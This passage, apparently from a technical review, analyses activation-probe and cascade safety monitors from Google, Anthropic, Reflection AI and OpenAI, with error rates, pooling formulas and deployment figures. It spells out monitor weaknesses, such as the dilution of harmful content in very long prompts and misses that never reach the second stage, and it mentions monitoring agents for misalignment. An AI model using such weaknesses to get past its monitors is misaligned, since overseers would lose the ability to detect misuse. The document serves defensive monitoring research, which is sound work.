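All of these probes except the mean probe compute several such scores, each with its own set of learned weights (called a head), and combine them. The table gives the error rates.

| Pooling | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed very long attacks |
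|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Maximum, default number of heads | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Rolling window (selected probe) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

All six probes look usable on short prompts. A developer who tested only on short prompts might have picked the attention probe, which misses seven out of eight very long attacks, or the 20-head maximum probe, which flags most of the very long harmless prompts.

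### Why length alone causes both errors

Kramár and colleagues built the very long prompts by adding whole code repositories on related subjects to short requests, up to a total of about a million tokens. The harmless requests came from the same set as the short test prompts, so a probe that flags the long version of a harmless request is mostly reacting to the added code.

Averaging fails because it dilutes the harmful part. Suppose 20 tokens express a harmful request, and an attention probe gives each of them e⁶ (about 403) times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the harmful ones get 89% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they get 0.9%, and the final score is almost the same as for harmless code. Dilution also explains why the attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, since hardly any short passage in them, harmful or innocent,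 can move its score.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution but gives every token a chance to set off the alarm. If a short prompt triggers a false alarm with probability p, and a long one is equivalent to k independent short ones, the long prompt triggers one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The rise from 1.12% to 82.14% corresponds to k = 153. Gao's calculation for long agent sessions follows the same rule, with steps in place of tokens.

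Averaging scores over a rolling window reduces noise before the probe takes the maximum. Suppose harmless tokens have independent scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the 20 harmful tokens score around 3 with the same spread. To flag only 1% of harmless 900,000-token prompts, a maximum probe needs a threshold of about 5.6, and it would then catch the harmful passage 9% of the time. Averages over ten tokens have a standard deviation of only 0.32, so a threshold of about 1.8 is enough, and the probe almost always catches the harmful passage. Real neighboring tokens have related scores, so averaging removes less noise than this, but the example shows why a run of high scores is better evidence of harm than a single spike.

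Length isn't the only factor, since the maximum probe with the default number of heads flagged only 7.76% of the long prompts. Chance probably contributes to the difference. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the threshold-setting data, which had no long prompts. They therefore couldn't select for good performance on long prompts, and maximum pooling's results varied especially widely between starting points.

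More varied training data also fixes the problem, as the last row of the table shows. With long prompts in training, the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of so many million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe achieved similar error rates on long prompts without training on any.

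This result is encouraging for benign shift, but the developers knew which shift to expect. They could see why length would cause trouble and choose a formula less sensitive to it. No pooling rule makes a detector less sensitive to an unfamiliar subject. On 12 ordinary classification datasets without a large shift, attention probes were among the best designs and did slightly better than the maximum and rolling-window versions. The choice of design therefore also depends on what traffic the developers expect.

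The weighted error can conceal such failures because it penalizes false alarms on long harmless prompts much more than missed long attacks. The attention probe that missed 87.88% of long attacks had a weighted error of 3.53%, slightly better than the 3.71% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model prompted to act as a guard. The 20-head maximum probe, which flagged most long harmless prompts, had a weighted error of 38.14%.

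### Why a cascade tolerates a weak first stage

Anthropic's researchers have studied probes mainly as the first stage of a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no compute. That performance is weak for a detector that refuses requests alone, but it can be enough for one that selects what to check further.

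If a case has to pass both stages to trigger a refusal, then

overall recall = R₁ × R₂

overall false alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

R₁ and F₁ are the first stage's recall and false alarm rate. R₂ and F₂ are the same rates for the second stage, measured on the cases it receives. A high F₁ does little harm to users if F₂ is low. But the second stage can't make up for a low R₁, because it never receives the cases the first stage missed.

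The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. Suppose a probe's scores for benign and harmful conversations follow bell curves of equal width whose centers are four standard deviations apart. Used alone with a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the probe would catch 76% of the harmful conversations. If its threshold were low enough to send 5.5% of benign conversations to a second stage, it would also send 99% of the harmful ones. The second stage would then have to clear 99.1% of the benign conversations it receives to bring the overall false alarm rate down to 0.05%.

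Benign shift mostly increases the compute such a system uses, as long as the second stage handles the new traffic well. If 5% of conversations were of an unfamiliar kind and the probe flagged half of them, the share going to the second stage would rise from 5.5% to 7.7%. Users would notice only some delay. But if the second stage was trained on the same narrow benign data, it may make the same mistakes, and then F₂ is high exactly where F₁ is high.

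The Gemini cascade instead uses two thresholds. It treats prompts that score below the lower one as harmless, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends only those in between to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone. They also report that a cascade of the probe and Flash can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap. This rule saves money on clear-cut attacks, but it doesn't send an unfamiliar harmless prompt with an extreme score to the language model, the weakness that the theory of open space predicts.

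OpenAI uses a longer cascade to monitor its own internal traffic for misaligned behavior by AI agents, a task closer to catching a deceptive assistant than to catching a malicious user. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the flagged cases, an agent that investigates them, a further automated investigation, and finally people.

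### A month of Anthropic's traffic

The clearest figures from live traffic come from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran a cascade on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system recorded what it would have done but did not refuse anything.

The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model, which cleared about 99% of what it received. The whole system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic. Refusing everything the probe flagged at that threshold would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

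The second decision isn't fully independent of the probe. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A harmless exchange with a high probe score therefore gets through only if its classifier score is clearly low. The combination works because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

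Cunningham and colleagues also designed the probe's training to suppress brief spikes. During training, they average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens and then weight the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zᵢ/τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged score at that position, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring passage gets the most weight, so a single confident false alarm adds a large loss. In a harmful exchange, an innocent opening scores low and gets little weight, so training doesn't push the probe to treat ordinary openings as harmful.

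Their thresholds also allow a rare comparison between public reference data and real traffic. For three earlier versions of the system, they calibrated the main classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On production traffic, the refusal rates were lower, at 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. WildChat may contain more borderline requests than Anthropic's traffic, much of which could be routine work. Whatever the reason, the rates on the two sources differed by a factor of up to about 2.8, though in this case the difference meant fewer alarms in production.

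Some groups of users can still fare much worse than the average over all traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the probe and the separate classifiers to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, though they don't say by how much. We would expect this from a detector of dangerous chemistry and biology, and a chemist could therefore have many more exchanges escalated than the 5.5% average suggests. The cascade protects such users only if the classifier is better than the probe at recognizing benign science.

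The paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for a system that Anthropic had described in 2025. But the two-stage version without a probe refused only 0.036% of production traffic, so adding the probe did not lower the refusal rate. The probe's main benefit in normal use was to cut the system's computation to about an eighth. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data more representative of production traffic could improve the classifiers.

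### One threshold on six kinds of benign traffic

Reflection AI's monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe, works without a second stage. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on sessions in which AI agents use tools, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Their paper, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, gives the most detailed breakdown of false alarms by source.

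A label for a whole session gives little information about which part is harmful. Alfano and colleagues therefore had a language model divide each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and assess each chunk by working through a fixed series of questions about their policy. A chunk got a label only if all the plausible answers led to the same verdict. The other chunks served as context but were not used for training or scoring. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many borderline cases from the test, and false alarms are probably most common in those cases.

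The probe keeps a memory of 128 numbers that it updates at every token. The type of network it uses, a minGRU, follows this rule for each number:

mₜ = (1 − gₜ)·mₜ₋₁ + gₜ·cₜ

Here mₜ is the memory after token t, cₜ is the new content from that token, and gₜ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. If gₜ were fixed at ½, the rule would be a moving average and would lose an early warning within a few dozen tokens. Because the gate depends on the token, the probe can keep the warning through thousands of irrelevant tokens.

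To test the chunk labels, Alfano and colleagues trained matched probes with one label per session instead. In one pair, the score for ranking harmful requests above harmless ones at low false alarm rates fell from 0.90 with chunk labels to 0.64 with session labels, where 0.5 is chance. For ranking whole sessions, the session labels did slightly better (0.958 against 0.947). Chunk labels therefore help a probe find the harmful part of a session, but not decide whether the session contains one.

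The Iris probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, using thresholds that flagged at most 5% of the benign sessions in the validation data. It flagged 5.44% of the benign test sessions. The language model Kimi K3, prompted to judge each chunk, detected 72.7% of harmful chunks. The gap was much smaller for whole sessions, where the probe detected 94.1% and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe's advantage comes mostly from flagging more of the harmful chunks within sessions that both detectors flag. Lowering the limit on flagged benign sessions from 5% to 1% reduced the probe's detection rate to 65.0% of harmful chunks and 80.2% of harmful sessions.

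The 5% refers to a particular mixture of difficult benign sessions. The table shows what the same thresholds did on different traffic.

| Traffic | Benign cases flagged | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding sessions | 0.56% | – |
| Synthetic agent sessions | 2.48% | 97.8% |
| Single cybersecurity requests from a public benchmark | 5.73% | 78.7% |
| Recorded deployment sessions | 6.93% | 92.5% |
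| Sessions based on data from the vendor Handshake | 9.64% | 98.1% |
| Sessions based on data from the vendor Gray Swan | 19.30% | 89.8% |

The highest false alarm rate is 34 times the lowest, although the Gray Swan figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points. A company that offered the model mainly for everyday coding would hardly notice the monitor, but one that sold the model to security testers could see alarms in a tenth or more of harmless sessions.

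The probe flagged benign deployment sessions almost three times as often as benign synthetic ones, even though the training data contained many sessions of both kinds and more than half came from deployment. One likely reason is that a single system generated the synthetic sessions, so they vary less than sessions with real users. A test on synthetic sessions alone would have badly underestimated the false alarm rate in deployment.

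About 45% of the deployment sessions in the test contain something harmful, however, which is far more than in normal use, so someone must have selected them. The everyday coding sessions are probably a better guide to ordinary users. They come from a public collection of real interactions with coding agents, and some run to a million tokens. The probe flagged about 18 of the 3,217 benign sessions. Kimi K3 flagged one, but it judged whole sessions after the fact, while the probe had to score every token as it came.

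False alarms also cluster in sessions that contain harm. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 21% of the benign chunks in these sessions, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly benign sessions. The probe's memory may keep its score high after a harmful request, even when the reply is harmless. Some of these alarms may be correct, because when Alfano and colleagues read the flagged chunks, many appeared harmful despite being labeled benign.

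More data of the right kinds would probably help, since performance was still improving at a million labeled chunks. But Alfano and colleagues found that training on simulated environments transferred mainly to other sessions from the same synthetic campaign, and that they needed examples from deployment and vendors to cover the rest. The main results of all three companies lack breakdowns by language or users' occupation, which would be the next thing to publish.

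### Misses that never raise an alarm

Of these figures, only Anthropic's escalation and refusal rates describe the full mix of live traffic. Google's short benign prompts include samples of real traffic, but the company assembled its test from separate datasets and weighted them. Its long prompts are artificial. Google has since put probes of this kind into user-facing versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues give no false alarm rate from that deployment. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research from January 2026, reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now deploy cascades that start with a probe.

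Anthropic's refusal rate was about 0.05% (500 refusals in a million exchanges), so the false alarm rate could not have been higher than that, even if every refusal was a mistake. We can't infer recall from the refusal rate, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a rate of zero, and so would a perfect monitor in a month without misuse.

All three companies rely on constructed tests to measure recall. Anthropic paid people to look for ways past its systems and counted the serious failures they found. The version with the lowest refusal rate, the two-stage cascade without a probe, had 0.0088 serious failures per thousand attempts, while the final system had 0.0051 and refused somewhat more traffic. Those rates come from five failures and one failure respectively, too few for a firm ranking, but they illustrate why a developer can't infer a system's miss rate from its false-alarm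 rate, or the reverse.

Finding misses in live traffic takes a lot of reading. Suppose a million exchanges contain 100 harmful ones and the monitor misses 20. Reviewers who read unflagged exchanges at random would have to read about 50,000 to find one miss. With a cascade, they can instead read the exchanges that the probe escalated and the second stage cleared. If half of the misses are there, reviewers would find one in about every 5,500 exchanges. The other ten, which the probe scored as harmless, would be as hard to find as before. OpenAI evaluates its internal monitors by combining audits of current traffic with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. Of these, only the recorded incidents show how a monitor handles real misbehavior that someone has already found by other means.
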